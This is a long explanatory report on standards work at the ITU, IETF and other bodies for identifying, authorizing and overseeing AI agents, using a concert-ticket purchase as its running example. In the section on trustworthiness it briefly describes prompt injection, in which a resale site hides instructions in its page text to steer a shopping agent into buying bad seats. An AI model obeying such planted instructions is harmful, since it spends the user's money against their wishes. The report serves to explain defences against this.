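# ITU trust standards for AI agents: identity, permission, records and human control

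## AI agents, technical standards and digital credentials

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out, for instance by finding a product online and paying for it. Agents now deal with shops, banks and other companies' software, but these businesses have no common way to check who sent an agent or what it is allowed to do. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a group to prepare standards for AI agents. According to ITU (2026), the group aims to settle who these agents are, when others can trust them and how people will remain in control.

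### One request to a ticket shop

Suppose a concert fan tells an agent to buy two tickets for next Saturday's 8 pm show, at up to $400 each. The agent finds seats at $380 and asks the shop to charge the fan's card. The fan's instruction comes from *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a note on shopping agents by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The shop receives a few lines of text containing the seats, the card details and, usually, a "User-Agent" line identifying the sending software. In the sample request in *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for web traffic, this line contains the name and version number of a command-line tool. The name doesn't prove what sent the request because, as the commentary site API Evangelist points out, it is a string that the software itself sets.

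So the shop does not know which program sent the request, who built it or runs it, or whether it is working for the cardholder or for somebody who stole the card. It cannot see that the fan set a limit of $400 or that $380 is within it. If the same program starts buying seats by the hundred, the shop does not know whom to call to stop it. Payment companies rarely had to ask any of this, because their systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a scheme for purchases by agents that Google announced in 2025, describes the problem this way.

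Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have gone to court over a real case of this kind. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop for the user. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the user's own browser exchanges all the data with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026, reasoning that the Assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon's computers. The court left that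 ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision concerns only the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon can still try claims in contract or tort. The result might have been different if Perplexity's own servers had contacted Amazon's. Under either result, a shop in Amazon's position still has to guess from behaviour whether a customer or a program is choosing the goods, or believe whatever name the software gives.

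### What counts as an agent

The ITU's terms of reference for the new group define an AI agent as autonomous software that interprets goals, forms an intent and acts on behalf of users, often by calling external tools, other programs' interfaces or other agents. A model, typically a large language model like those used in chatbots, drives the agent's behaviour.

A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside this definition, since a fan who asks it about good seats still has to buy them. The same model becomes an agent once it has a browser and a card number. A script does act, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. If it was written to buy the two cheapest seats, it will buy them even if a pillar blocks the view. An ordinary browser doesn't choose the requests it sends, because a person does the clicking.

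Real systems combine language models with ordinary code. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report on standards workshops, advises developers to leave judgement to an agent's model and to write rules that must apply the same way every time in ordinary code. The code can then handle access tokens and other secrets without passing them through the model. The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, goes further by treating any participant whose messages a language model handles as a potential attacker and barring such models from the screen on which the user gives consent.

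Other documents define agents differently. In the web standard, a "user agent" is any program that starts a request, including one in a light bulb, and the term does not imply that a human is present. *HTTP Agent Profile*, a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, defines an agent as any program that sends web requests without a human directing each one, which includes crawlers and simple scripts. That wider definition suits a website that wants to separate people from automation. The ITU's is better for asking whether software will follow its instructions, because a programmer can tell what a script will do by reading its code, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large model. Comet's Assistant fits both the ITU's definition and the draft's, but neither would have helped Amazon detect it, because its requests come from the customer's own browser.

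### The parties to a request

| Party | Meaning | In the ticket purchase | In the Amazon dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that builds or sells the model, the agent or the platform it runs on | The maker of the shopping agent | Perplexity |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs a particular agent | The fan, or a concierge company that runs agents for its customers | Arguable: the user starts the Assistant, Perplexity's servers steer it |
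| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The fan | The Amazon customer |
| Relying party | The service that must decide whether to accept the agent's request | The ticket shop | Amazon |

One company can fill several of these roles, and companies can also share a role. In AP2, the merchant, the payment processor and the firm that supplies the card credential each make their own checks, so a single ticket purchase can involve three relying parties.

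"Principal" is a term from agency law, under which an agent can bind its principal when it acts with actual authority. That authority may be express, like the fan's instruction, or implied, as when somebody asks for the regular grocery order every Sunday and leaves the details open. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems. Here the word only names a role and doesn't settle whether a court would hold the fan to a purchase that the agent got wrong.

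### Standards, laws and rivals

A technical standard is a published document that sets out requirements precisely enough for separate companies to build products that work together. Requirements are often marked with words in capital letters. Under the AP2 specification, for example, a merchant MUST receive a signed authorization from the agent before completing a sale. A merchant that ignores this requirement breaks no law, but it cannot claim to follow the protocol, and other companies' software may not work with it.

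The ITU calls its finished standards Recommendations and does not enforce them. The Next Web (2026) observed that the ITU's influence depends on whether industry and governments adopt them. By contrast, Perplexity could not opt out of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law that carries criminal penalties. A standard can become binding if a law or contract requires companies to follow it.

Standards bodies usually work by consensus. The IETF publishes its standards as the agreed view of its community after public review, and the ITU's new group must also approve its output by consensus. This process is slow and requires competitors to work together. The main reason to do it is that a shared format saves work. If 20 agent vendors each identify agents in their own way, 1,000 shops need a separate arrangement with each vendor, or 20,000 arrangements in total. With one shared format, each of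 the 1,020 companies does the work once.

Payment companies seem to find the case for a common standard persuasive. When PayPal explained its support for AP2, it warned that integrations would be fragmented without one. The National Law Review's *From E-Commerce to A-Commerce* (2025) lists American Express, Mastercard and Adyen among the protocol's other backers, several of which compete for the same merchants.

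A platform large enough to push its own format onto the shops does win, at least for a while, so an ITU presentation overstates the case for shared standards with the line "Nobody wins if every platform invents its own identity model." The Next Web expects the companies deploying agents to have set de facto standards before the ITU's group reports. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's expert group on security standards, is in a hurry for much the same reason. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he expects a wave of new agent products and sees no model for securing them in an interoperable way, since the existing protections are bespoke products from separate providers.

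### Four tools for checking a request

The proposals for agents mostly build on tools that engineers already use, and the ticket purchase is enough to show how each one works.

Start with a key pair. The agent's software generates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign the message *m* ("two seats, Saturday, 8 pm, $380 each") it computes a signature

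*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and sends *m* and *s* together. The shop then runs

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*)

and gets "true" only if somebody used the matching private key on exactly that message. If anyone along the way changes two seats to twenty, the check fails. Copying the whole signed request and sending it a second time would still pass, so designers add a time or a one-off number to the message. The shop now knows that whoever holds this key sent this request. It does not know who that is.

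A certificate fills that gap. An issuer checks who controls the key and signs a short statement that this public key belongs to this named party until a certain date. The shop keeps a list of issuers it accepts, along with their public keys, and checks the issuer's signature just as it checked the agent's. It needs no earlier dealings with the agent's operator. Online shopping already uses certificates to identify shops. Before the fan's browser sends a card number to a secure web address, it checks the shop's certificate, but the shop ordinarily doesn't ask the browser for one. Certificates for agents would let the shop check the other side too. The usual format, X.509, is an ITU standard. The group's terms of reference propose studying whether it can evolve to suit agents, and describe it as one mechanism among several.

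Participants in an ITU session on agent identity said that cryptographically linking an agent to the party it represents is not enough unless others also trust the credential and its issuer. A certificate from a careless issuer provides little assurance.

Knowing who runs the agent does not show that the fan gave it permission. The fan could give the agent the password to the shop account, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains the problems with this. The agent would get everything the account allows, with no time limit, and the fan could cut it off only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other program that uses it. Under OAuth, the fan signs in with the shop directly and approves the agent's request. The shop's authorization server then gives the agent an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime, such as "buy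 tickets on this account until 6 pm today". The agent sends the token with its request, and the shop serves the request if the token is valid, unexpired and covers what the agent wants. In the simplest version, a token works for whoever holds it, so it should have a short lifetime to limit how long a thief could use it.

A token is useful only at services that accept tokens from that authorization server. If the fan wants the agent to try ten ticket sites, it needs something all ten can check, such as a verifiable credential. An issuer signs a set of claims about a subject, and a holder keeps the signed claims and shows them to any verifier who trusts the issuer. CADE's *W3C publishes draft update to verifiable credentials standard* gives driving licences and diplomas as examples. The format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which made version 2.0 a finished standard in May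 2025, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported. The holder can be someone other than the subject. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) mentions a parent who holds a child's credentials, and by the same logic an agent could carry a credential about the fan.

AP2 uses a related signed format, and with it the ticket purchase goes like this:

1. The fan reads the limits on a trusted screen and signs them: two tickets, this show, at most $400 each, with an early expiry. The signed statement includes the agent's public key.
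2. The agent finds the $380 seats and signs that particular purchase with its own private key.
3. The agent sends the shop both documents, leaving out any parts of the fan's statement that have no bearing on this sale.
4. The shop checks both signatures and the expiry, then checks that the purchase falls within the limits.

Even then, the ticket shop may refuse. Under the W3C document, a verifier first establishes that a credential is authentic and current, then applies its own business rules before relying on the claims. The shop might allow only one seat per customer, or bar agents.

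Certificates and credentials are also only as secure as the signatures they rely on. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards institute NIST. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affected no production system. It would therefore be unwise to write a standard for agents now that depends on one signature scheme and provides no way to replace it.

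### Who is acting, and how it will behave

An agent can buy the wrong tickets even when every check passes, and the signatures would not show the mistake. The keys may be genuine, the issuer reputable, and the $380 purchase within the limits the fan approved, including a $400 maximum. But the agent may have taken "next Saturday" to mean the Saturday after, or a resale site may have hidden instructions in its page text, a trick known as prompt injection, and steered the agent to bad seats at $399.

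Amazon complained that it could not identify the Assistant, yet the Assistant may well have bought just what customers asked for. Amazon offered evidence that the Assistant might pick a worse price or product, but the appeals court found this evidence comparatively weak and abstract, according to Cooley's summary.

Amir Banifatemi, who co-chairs the ITU's group, drew the same distinction in the ITU's announcement, saying that identity tells us who is acting, while "trustworthiness tells us how that actor can be expected to behave". The terms of reference follow this split, listing possible outputs on agent identity separately from those on a trust framework. They also treat trust as something a relying party has to keep re-evaluating as the agent works.

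The second question does depend on the first. A shop that had trouble with an agent can act on that experience only if it recognises the agent when it comes back. This problem rarely arises inside a single company, because the company controls the software it runs. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, once agents deal with customers, suppliers and regulators, their designers have to spell out the identity, authority and accountability that everyone inside the company could take for granted.

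## What the ITU is writing and what other bodies are writing

A ticket shop can recognise a returning agent only if the shop and the agent's vendor use the same format to identify it, and somebody has to define that format. The ITU's expert group on security standards alone is working on 25 texts about agents. The IETF, the Linux Foundation and several other bodies are working on related problems, and governments and engineers disagree about how much of this work the ITU should do.

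### How an ITU text becomes a Recommendation

The ITU's members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Its standardization arm, ITU-T, works through study groups, which divide their subjects into numbered "Questions". Study Group 17 handles security. When members agree to write a document, it becomes a work item under one of the Questions, with a working name such as X.sr-AI, and they revise the draft from one meeting to the next.

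A focus group works before this stage. Anyone with a free ITU account can take part, including people whose employers are not members. The group can study a subject, define terms and draft specifications, but it cannot adopt them. It passes its output to the parent study group or to another standards body. If neither takes it up, the output remains a report.

The traditional approval process is one of two ways a study group can finish a Recommendation, and the ITU uses it for texts that may touch on regulation or policy. The study group first "determines" the draft, meaning that it judges the text mature enough to put before governments. The ITU then consults its member states, and the study group may go on to a decision only if at least 70% of the states that reply agree. When the study group decides, a single member state can normally block the text by objecting.

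The ITU uses the alternative approval process for more purely technical texts. The study group "consents" to the draft, and the ITU posts it online for a four-week Last Call. If no member makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. A text that a study group has determined or consented to is therefore not yet a standard. Study groups also issue technical reports, which set no requirements and need only the group's agreement.

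Study Group 17 has mostly chosen the traditional route for its work on agents. ITU (2026) lists 20 new work items that the group's participants agreed on in early April, with the planned route for each. Six later appeared in the group's programme on agents. Five of these are draft Recommendations that will take the traditional route, so governments will have a formal say on them, and the sixth is a technical report. Four other items on the list, including guidelines against the malicious use of proxies, will take the alternative route. The last step of the traditional route can be quick. The group scheduled a three-hour online plenary on 9 April to approve X.1901, an age assurance standard it shares with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

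### From a security strategy to a meeting in Paris

In October 2024 the ITU's standardization assembly, meeting in New Delhi, made trust an explicit part of Study Group 17's mandate. The group opened its AI security strategy that December, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. In April 2025 it set up a correspondence group to write the strategy. One aim, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), is to make Study Group 17 the lead group for AI security within ITU-T. The contact addresses in that document belong to Broadcom, China Unicom, Thales, the Chinese government research academy CAICT and South Africa's research council, which suggests who does the drafting.

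Agents soon became a growing part of this work. On 11 July 2025, Study Group 17 held a workshop on agent security and agent identity at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. It then sent the workshop report to the IETF and asked for comments before its December plenary (ITU-T Study Group 17, *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations*, 2025). A second workshop, on identities for humans and agents, drew 277 people on 30 and 31 March 2026, 177 of them online. On 9 April, the study group created a new Question 16 on the security of AI and agents.

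The plenary of 1 to 10 June 2026 approved the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), and the ITU launched it on 9 July at the AI for Good summit. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments backed the group by consensus and that the launch drew more than 400 participants, including 48 companies. Its co-chairs are Debora Comparin, a standardization expert at the French technology company Thales, and Amir Banifatemi of the IT services firm Cognizant.

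FG-TIDA scheduled its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, and no account of the results had appeared by 5 December. The second meeting will probably be on 26 and 27 January 2027, in the middle of the study group's plenary in Geneva. Biometric Update gave those dates in November, more recently than the study group's June listing of 19 January, the day before the plenary opens. A third meeting is due in Dubai in the week of 4 May.

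### Human control without AI governance

The focus group's terms of reference cover trust management and digital identity for people and for agents, including agents that control robots. They exclude agent protocols, AI governance, and digital ID and its content, which ITU calls a national matter outside its scope. The group must also avoid subjects that ITU study groups already cover, and the chairs decide each case as it comes up.

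The group can probably do its work despite two of these exclusions. Because protocols are excluded, it can define a credential for agents but not the messages that carry it, so it will need whoever writes those protocols to leave room for one. National ID is also excluded, but the group can still work out how a service in one country might read and trust an identity from another without telling either country what an ID should contain.

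The exclusion of AI governance is harder to reconcile with the rest of the programme, parts of which address what most people would call governance questions. ITU promised in its launch announcement to develop frameworks that preserve meaningful human control when agents execute financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure. An annex to the terms of reference proposes a study of human oversight that would cover what should trigger an intervention, when an agent should escalate to a person, what the audit trail must contain and how to assign accountability, all "without becoming operationally prohibitive at scale".

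One solution is to separate the mechanism from the policy. This seems to be the intent of the terms of reference, which use the term "technical-policy" throughout and allow references to regulation only where a technical decision strictly needs them. On this reading, the group could specify the message that pauses an agent, the components that must obey it and the record it leaves. It could also define a field meaning "ask a person before spending more than this amount". The amount itself would come from a law, a contract or the user. In the ticket purchase, the fan's $400 would go in that field.

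OAuth has worked in much this way for years. The standard defines how programs pass a token's scope to each other, and each service decides which scopes exist. But under such a standard, an operator who sets the spending limit at a million dollars would comply as fully as one who sets it at $400, so compliance alone would not show that anybody is in control.

Two of the proposed topics are harder to divide this way. Who is accountable for an agent's mistake is a legal question, whatever format the answer takes. Deciding how much oversight is "prohibitive" requires weighing the operator's costs against the safety of everyone the agent deals with. The annex only lists examples of what members could propose, so the group may never take up either topic. If it does, any government that wants the exclusion enforced will have good grounds to object.

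### The 25 drafts

The fullest public account of the drafts is ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF dated 26 June. The study group had eight work items on agentic AI before its June plenary, which added 17 more. Fifteen of the 25 belong to Question 16, the new Question on AI security, and six belong to the Question on identity management. The additions are part of a wider expansion of the study group's work. According to Biometric Update, it has more than 200 work items in all and added 71 in June.

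The June plenary approved none of the 25 agent items, consented to none and agreed no technical reports on the subject. It determined one, X.sr-AI, which sets security requirements for AI systems in general and serves as a foundation for the texts on agents. The group scheduled further online plenaries for 7 October and 9 December, and the next full plenary runs from 20 to 29 January 2027. In mid-November Biometric Update still reported 25 agent items.

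Judging by their working names, ten of the 25 items are technical reports, so the work will produce fewer than 25 standards even if every draft succeeds. Two of these reports, on cryptographic trust scores and on an "accountability manifest" for agents, are supposed to define "normative" mechanisms, which is odd because technical reports set no requirements. Perhaps their sponsors hope to turn them into Recommendations later.

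The list also reflects who belongs to the ITU. One draft covers agents that manage and defend 5G and 6G networks, another covers a trust framework for telecommunication networks, and a third covers "telco-grade" identity. One item covers public health services, and another covers weaknesses in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents. A ticket shop could also use several of the identity drafts, but none of the 25 items is mainly about online shopping. The focus group's terms of reference do propose a study of what agents need to make payments.

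Elsewhere in the ITU, work on agents is further along. Study Group 21, which handles multimedia, has a 2025 Recommendation, F.748.46, on testing agents built on large models. According to ITU's *AI Agents*, it covers how to rate their visual perception, content generation, memory and planning. The same study group wrote F.748.93, on interoperability between agents, which defines common task and message objects so that one agent can hand work to another. Together, the two documents cover what agents can do and how they exchange work, so a relying party would still need another basis for deciding whether to accept an agent's request.

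F.748.93 comes close to being an agent protocol, which FG-TIDA may not write. Study Group 11, which deals with signalling, has started a report on networking for AI-agent collaboration, announced in its *LS on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026). At least three ITU study groups are therefore working on agents, and they write to one another about overlaps much as they write to outside bodies. In August, for instance, a Ukrainian company proposed that Study Group 17 reply to Study Group 21 about F.748.93.

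### The other bodies

Two protocols that agents already use come from outside the formal standards bodies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to one another. Both are now projects of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. Companies can adopt a new version as soon as its maintainers release it, without a vote by governments.

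The IETF divides its work more finely, with a separate group for each piece, according to its slides *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026). The slides were for a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026 about forming another group, agentproto, to standardise the sessions in which agents and tools exchange data.

| Body | Mandate | Status of work relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| IETF: WIMSE | Identity for software workloads | Existing working group |
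| IETF: OAuth | Authorization | Existing working group |
| IETF: DAWN | Discovery of agents and other software | Seeking to become a working group as of July 2026 |
| IETF: agentproto | Sessions between agents and tools | Seeking to become a working group as of July 2026 |
| Linux Foundation | Open-source projects | MCP and A2A in use |
| NIST | US standards institute | Applying existing identity and authorization standards to agents |
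| ISO/IEC | International standards across industries | Joint texts with Study Group 17; exchanges on agents in public health |
| OpenID Foundation | Sign-in standards built on OAuth | Invited to join FG-TIDA in July 2026 |
| W3C | Web standards | Verifiable Credentials 2.0 finished in 2025, for general use |
| ETSI | European telecoms and IT standards | Exchanges with Study Group 17 on testing cyber resilience |

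The Vienna meeting went well for its organisers except on scope. Participants judged the IETF the right place for the work by 158 to 30. They rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38, but still favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51. These figures come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent and that still marks speakers' names as provisional. Shows of hands do not bind the IETF, and the organisers left to revise the charter on a mailing list.

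The agentproto charter excludes agent behaviour but includes one human check, a protocol step for user confirmation. FG-TIDA excludes protocols but plans to study behaviour and human oversight. If both groups stay within these scopes, agentproto will define how an agent asks its user for approval, and FG-TIDA will study when it should ask. This division could work if the two groups talk to each other.

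However, some questions may not be covered by any of these bodies. At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, and asked who would define a lasting record of which person or company is responsible for an agent. The organisers had assigned identity to the WIMSE and OAuth groups, but Ihsanullah noted that those groups work on credentials for software while it is running, and the draft minutes record no answer to the question.

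Arnaud Taddei, the chair of Study Group 17, says regulators in China, Korea, the EU and the US are already acting on agents. Singapore has tested, in a closed trial, an agent that guided applicants through a mock application for social assistance. Chinese organisations are also active in the international bodies. People from Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile presented much of the agentproto proposal, and Study Group 17 planned a week of meetings in Chongqing in September.

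### The case for the ITU

Supporters of the ITU as a venue tend to run several claims together. Laid out one at a time, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents will deal with public services and will act across borders.
2. Their credentials will be useful there only if governments accept them.
3. Governments are likelier to accept a standard they had a say in.
4. The ITU gives nearly every government a say, including those of poor countries.
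5. Without a common venue, each country or company will build its own system, and the systems will not work together.

There is good evidence for the first claim in public services but little across borders, where the use of agents is still mostly a forecast. Biometric Update describes a service in Abu Dhabi that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and one in Ukraine that lets citizens request income certificates in a chat. Both are in use, but they are domestic, and a government can run a domestic agent without anyone else's standard.

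The second claim is almost true by definition for public services, because the government is the relying party. It is weaker for private trade, where a ticket shop, for example, cares more about whether its payment processor will accept an agent's credential than about whether a ministry will.

For the third, supporters can point to the World Bank, which is working with the ITU on agent identity. The Bank uses international standards when it assesses countries' systems, designs projects and sets procurement requirements. A Recommendation included in those requirements would reach many countries that have no agent policy of their own. X.509, the ITU's certificate format, supports their case less clearly. Browsers use an IETF profile of it, which spread because browser makers and certificate issuers adopted it.

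Attendance figures support the claim about poor countries reasonably well. At the June plenary, 32 of the 53 countries and territories that registered were World Bank clients, and 19 of those qualify for support from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The IETF lets anybody take part but has no seats for countries, so a government's influence there depends on the engineers it sends. But 53 is a little over a quarter of the ITU's membership, and a state that doesn't attend gets little from its seat.

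Comparin says the focus group wants to avoid repeating the fragmentation of human digital identity, where countries' systems still work poorly together after years of effort. But the ITU existed throughout those years and had its own identity standards, so a common venue evidently isn't enough to make systems work together. It is also too early to be sure that today's variety is a problem. In the Vienna chat, Grace Rachmany suggested that what the organisers called fragmentation might just be early experimentation.

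### The case against

The ITU's critics worry first about duplication. The DNS Research Federation wrote that the ITU's 2024 assembly left the ITU well placed to standardise emerging technologies, but at the risk of repeating work under way elsewhere. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes any expansion of the ITU's mandate into areas managed by multistakeholder bodies, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. For agents, some of the best evidence for the concern about duplication comes from the ITU itself. In its June letter, ITU-T Study Group 17, which had just opened 17 new work items, asked the IETF to draw up a table of overlaps between the two bodies' work.

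Critics can also point out that Study Group 17 has been working on agents since December 2024 but had approved no text on them by the end of June 2026, when MCP and A2A were already in wide use. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, says in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that consensus is much more difficult in a more fragmented world. In the same article, the president of the UN General Assembly calls agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". This applies less to the ITU, because a study group never needs all of them to be present.

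On speed, Taddei answers that standards usually follow a mature market, but this work had to start early because agents are already acting without verifiable identity or proof of authority. The IETF is not obviously faster than the ITU. In July it had not agreed on what an agentproto group should do, and one participant, Stephen Farrell, wanted to wait until somebody else had produced a proof of concept. If speed matters most, the Linux Foundation has the advantage over both the ITU and the IETF.

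State influence is the oldest complaint about the ITU. The DNS Research Federation says that non-democratic governments have tried for two decades to give the ITU an active role in governing the internet and setting its standards, which would reduce the role of the IETF and similar bodies. Under the ITU's traditional approval process, one determined government can hold up a text. Still, most people would want governments to have a say in the rules for an agent that applies for a disability card. State influence would be more dangerous if the ITU set rules for every agent on the web, but FG-TIDA's exclusion of protocols and national ID makes that harder.

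Access is a related problem. FG-TIDA is open to everyone, but its parent, Study Group 17, restricts its plenaries to members and guests of the chair and keeps most of its working papers behind an ITU login. Taddei has offered free expert passes to IETF participants who ask, but these only help individuals, and a company that reads about a draft in the news still cannot look it up.

The strongest objection to ITU standards for agents seems to be that the people who build agents mostly work outside the ITU. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes identity specialists who already had tested tools, including OAuth and a workload identity system called SPIFFE, and preferred to build agent identity from them. The IETF has a milder version of the same problem. In Vienna, 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. Still, someone from MCP,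 a project that agents depend on, had proposed a change to the agentproto charter.

These arguments favour a limited role for the ITU. It has real advantages when a public service in one country has to decide whether to trust an agent from another, but few when two companies need a message format by next quarter. FG-TIDA's terms of reference, with their ban on protocols, already come close to this limited role. Study Group 17's own work programme goes well beyond it, with drafts on service interfaces and on how agents call tools.

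### The IETF's reply and the conference in Doha

In its June letter, Study Group 17 asked the IETF for its plans on agent security and invited IETF engineers to join the focus group. It proposed that the two bodies agree on a common "identity stack" for agents and humans, starting from an ITU draft. It also suggested aligning their leaderships and asked for time to present ITU work in Vienna. The deadline for a response was 31 August.

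ITU (2026) logged a reply from the IETF dated 1 September. The reply, *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (IETF, 2026), is available only to ITU account holders. An earlier exchange gives some idea of how such approaches can go. When Study Group 17 proposed a common definition of "zero trust", the practice of checking every request wherever it comes from, the IETF answered that its community had not reached consensus that it wanted to do the work, and that this did not mean it agreed with any outcome.

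Taddei had made part of the case in person at the Vienna meeting, where he spoke against an IETF framework for agents, suggested using ITU work and asked the group not to redefine identity concepts that others were already handling. Several others also wanted a smaller scope, but for different reasons. Hardly anyone took up his suggestion about the ITU, at least in the draft minutes.

Governments met in November at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which sets the ITU's direction every four years. The Council of the EU's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) sets out the position the EU took to the conference, which its ministers had approved on 8 June. The EU supports an ITU that concentrates on its mandate, and it backs the multistakeholder model for governing the internet. This is close to the Internet Society's view, though the EU also wants an ITU that is fit for the future,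 which leaves some room for work on AI.

The conference ended on 27 November with 179 states taking part. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. The word "support" is broad enough to be acceptable both to governments that want the ITU to write standards for agents and to those that want it to help others write them. The priorities IT-Online lists do not mention agents or say which body should lead, so the dispute goes back to Study Group 17 and the IETF, and neither can make the other drop any of its work.

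## Identifying an AI agent

The ITU and the IETF are both writing drafts on agent identity, and people in both bodies use "identity" to mean several different things. A ticket shop, for example, has to distinguish these meanings because an agent can pass a check for one and fail a check for another.

### Identification and related checks

Identifying an agent means establishing which of the possible agents it is. This takes an identifier, a string that refers to exactly one agent within an agreed set of names. An agent can have several identifiers, but an identifier shared by two agents can't distinguish them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) separates the identifier from its attributes, such as the operator's name or a list of past incidents, which people can look up once they have the identifier.

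Authentication proves that a request comes from the party the identifier refers to, usually with a signature. Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and where. Discovery, which happens earlier, is finding out that an agent exists and how to reach it. ITU lists these as separate layers of an "identity stack", alongside authorization and delegation, in its terms of reference for the focus group.

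Suppose a concierge company runs an agent called concierge.example/agent/tickets and keeps its private key on a company server. A thief copies the key to a laptop and orders tickets under the agent's name. Identification works because the shop looks up the name and finds exactly one agent. Authentication also passes because the signature matches, even though the concierge company didn't place the order. Attestation would fail because the laptop cannot produce signed evidence that it is the company's server running the company's software.

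Conversely, a new agent on a rented server might have perfect evidence of its software but no name that the shop can look up. An agent that passes every check may still not be listed in any directory, in which case the fan could never have discovered it.

### Six things an identifier can refer to

Even for identification alone, the question "which agent is this?" can have several correct answers. *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI* (Comparin, 2026), presented at the ITU's March workshop, sorts them into four layers, which are the first four rows below. The last two rows draw on a rival model from *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Fayad, 2026), presented at an ITU workshop in June. That model has layers for the responsible human, the organisation behind the agent, and the agent itself with its model and version.

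| Layer | What the identifier refers to | Existing scheme | In the ticket purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol client | A software client within one protocol | OAuth client ID | The ID under which the shop's authorization server knows the concierge's software |
| Lasting agent | The agent as one entity, wherever it runs | Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed naming system | "Concierge ticket agent" |
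| Service | An address that others can reach over the network | Domain Name System (DNS) | api.concierge.example |
| Workload | A running process, or several that share one identity | WIMSE, SPIFFE | The process handling this fan's order |
| Operator | The person or organisation running the agent | Certificates or credentials for organisations | The concierge company |
| Model | The model that drives the agent | Vendors' own version names | The language model in use today |

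Comparin wrote "Accountability?" beside the four layers. The question is fair, because a client ID or a network address may lead to a responsible company but does not have to. This is a good reason to add the operator as a separate layer.

Each layer needs its own identifier, credential, issuer and method of authentication. Comparin showed a grid for recording the methods, filled in only for WIMSE, and asked the audience to help complete it.

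The workshop slides also mention a "hot debate" about whether an agent is simply a workload. Lombardo argues that it is, because an agent needs an identifier, credentials, authentication and authorization, just as other server software does. On this view, agents differ from other workloads mainly in risk, since they choose their actions while running and often cross from one company's systems to another's. Supporters of this view can also cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which already let customers' workloads sign in without a fixed API key.

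Still, a workload identity is valid only within one trust domain, a set of systems under a common authority, and Fayad lists trust between organisations among the things SPIFFE lacks. An agent can also outlast the process it runs in. If the concierge moves its agent to a new server every night, the process ends, but customers would say they are using the same agent. Agents therefore seem to need one identifier for the running process and another for the agent that continues across processes.

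### Finding and naming agents

The IETF's DAWN group, which was still seeking working group status in July, now has it. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how a client obtains basic public facts about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. The group will work on discovery within a local network, within a single organisation, and between cooperating parties on the public internet. The charter excludes internet-wide search, so a fan's agent could ask for all the agents at ticketshop.example but could not search the whole internet for anyone with seats for Saturday.

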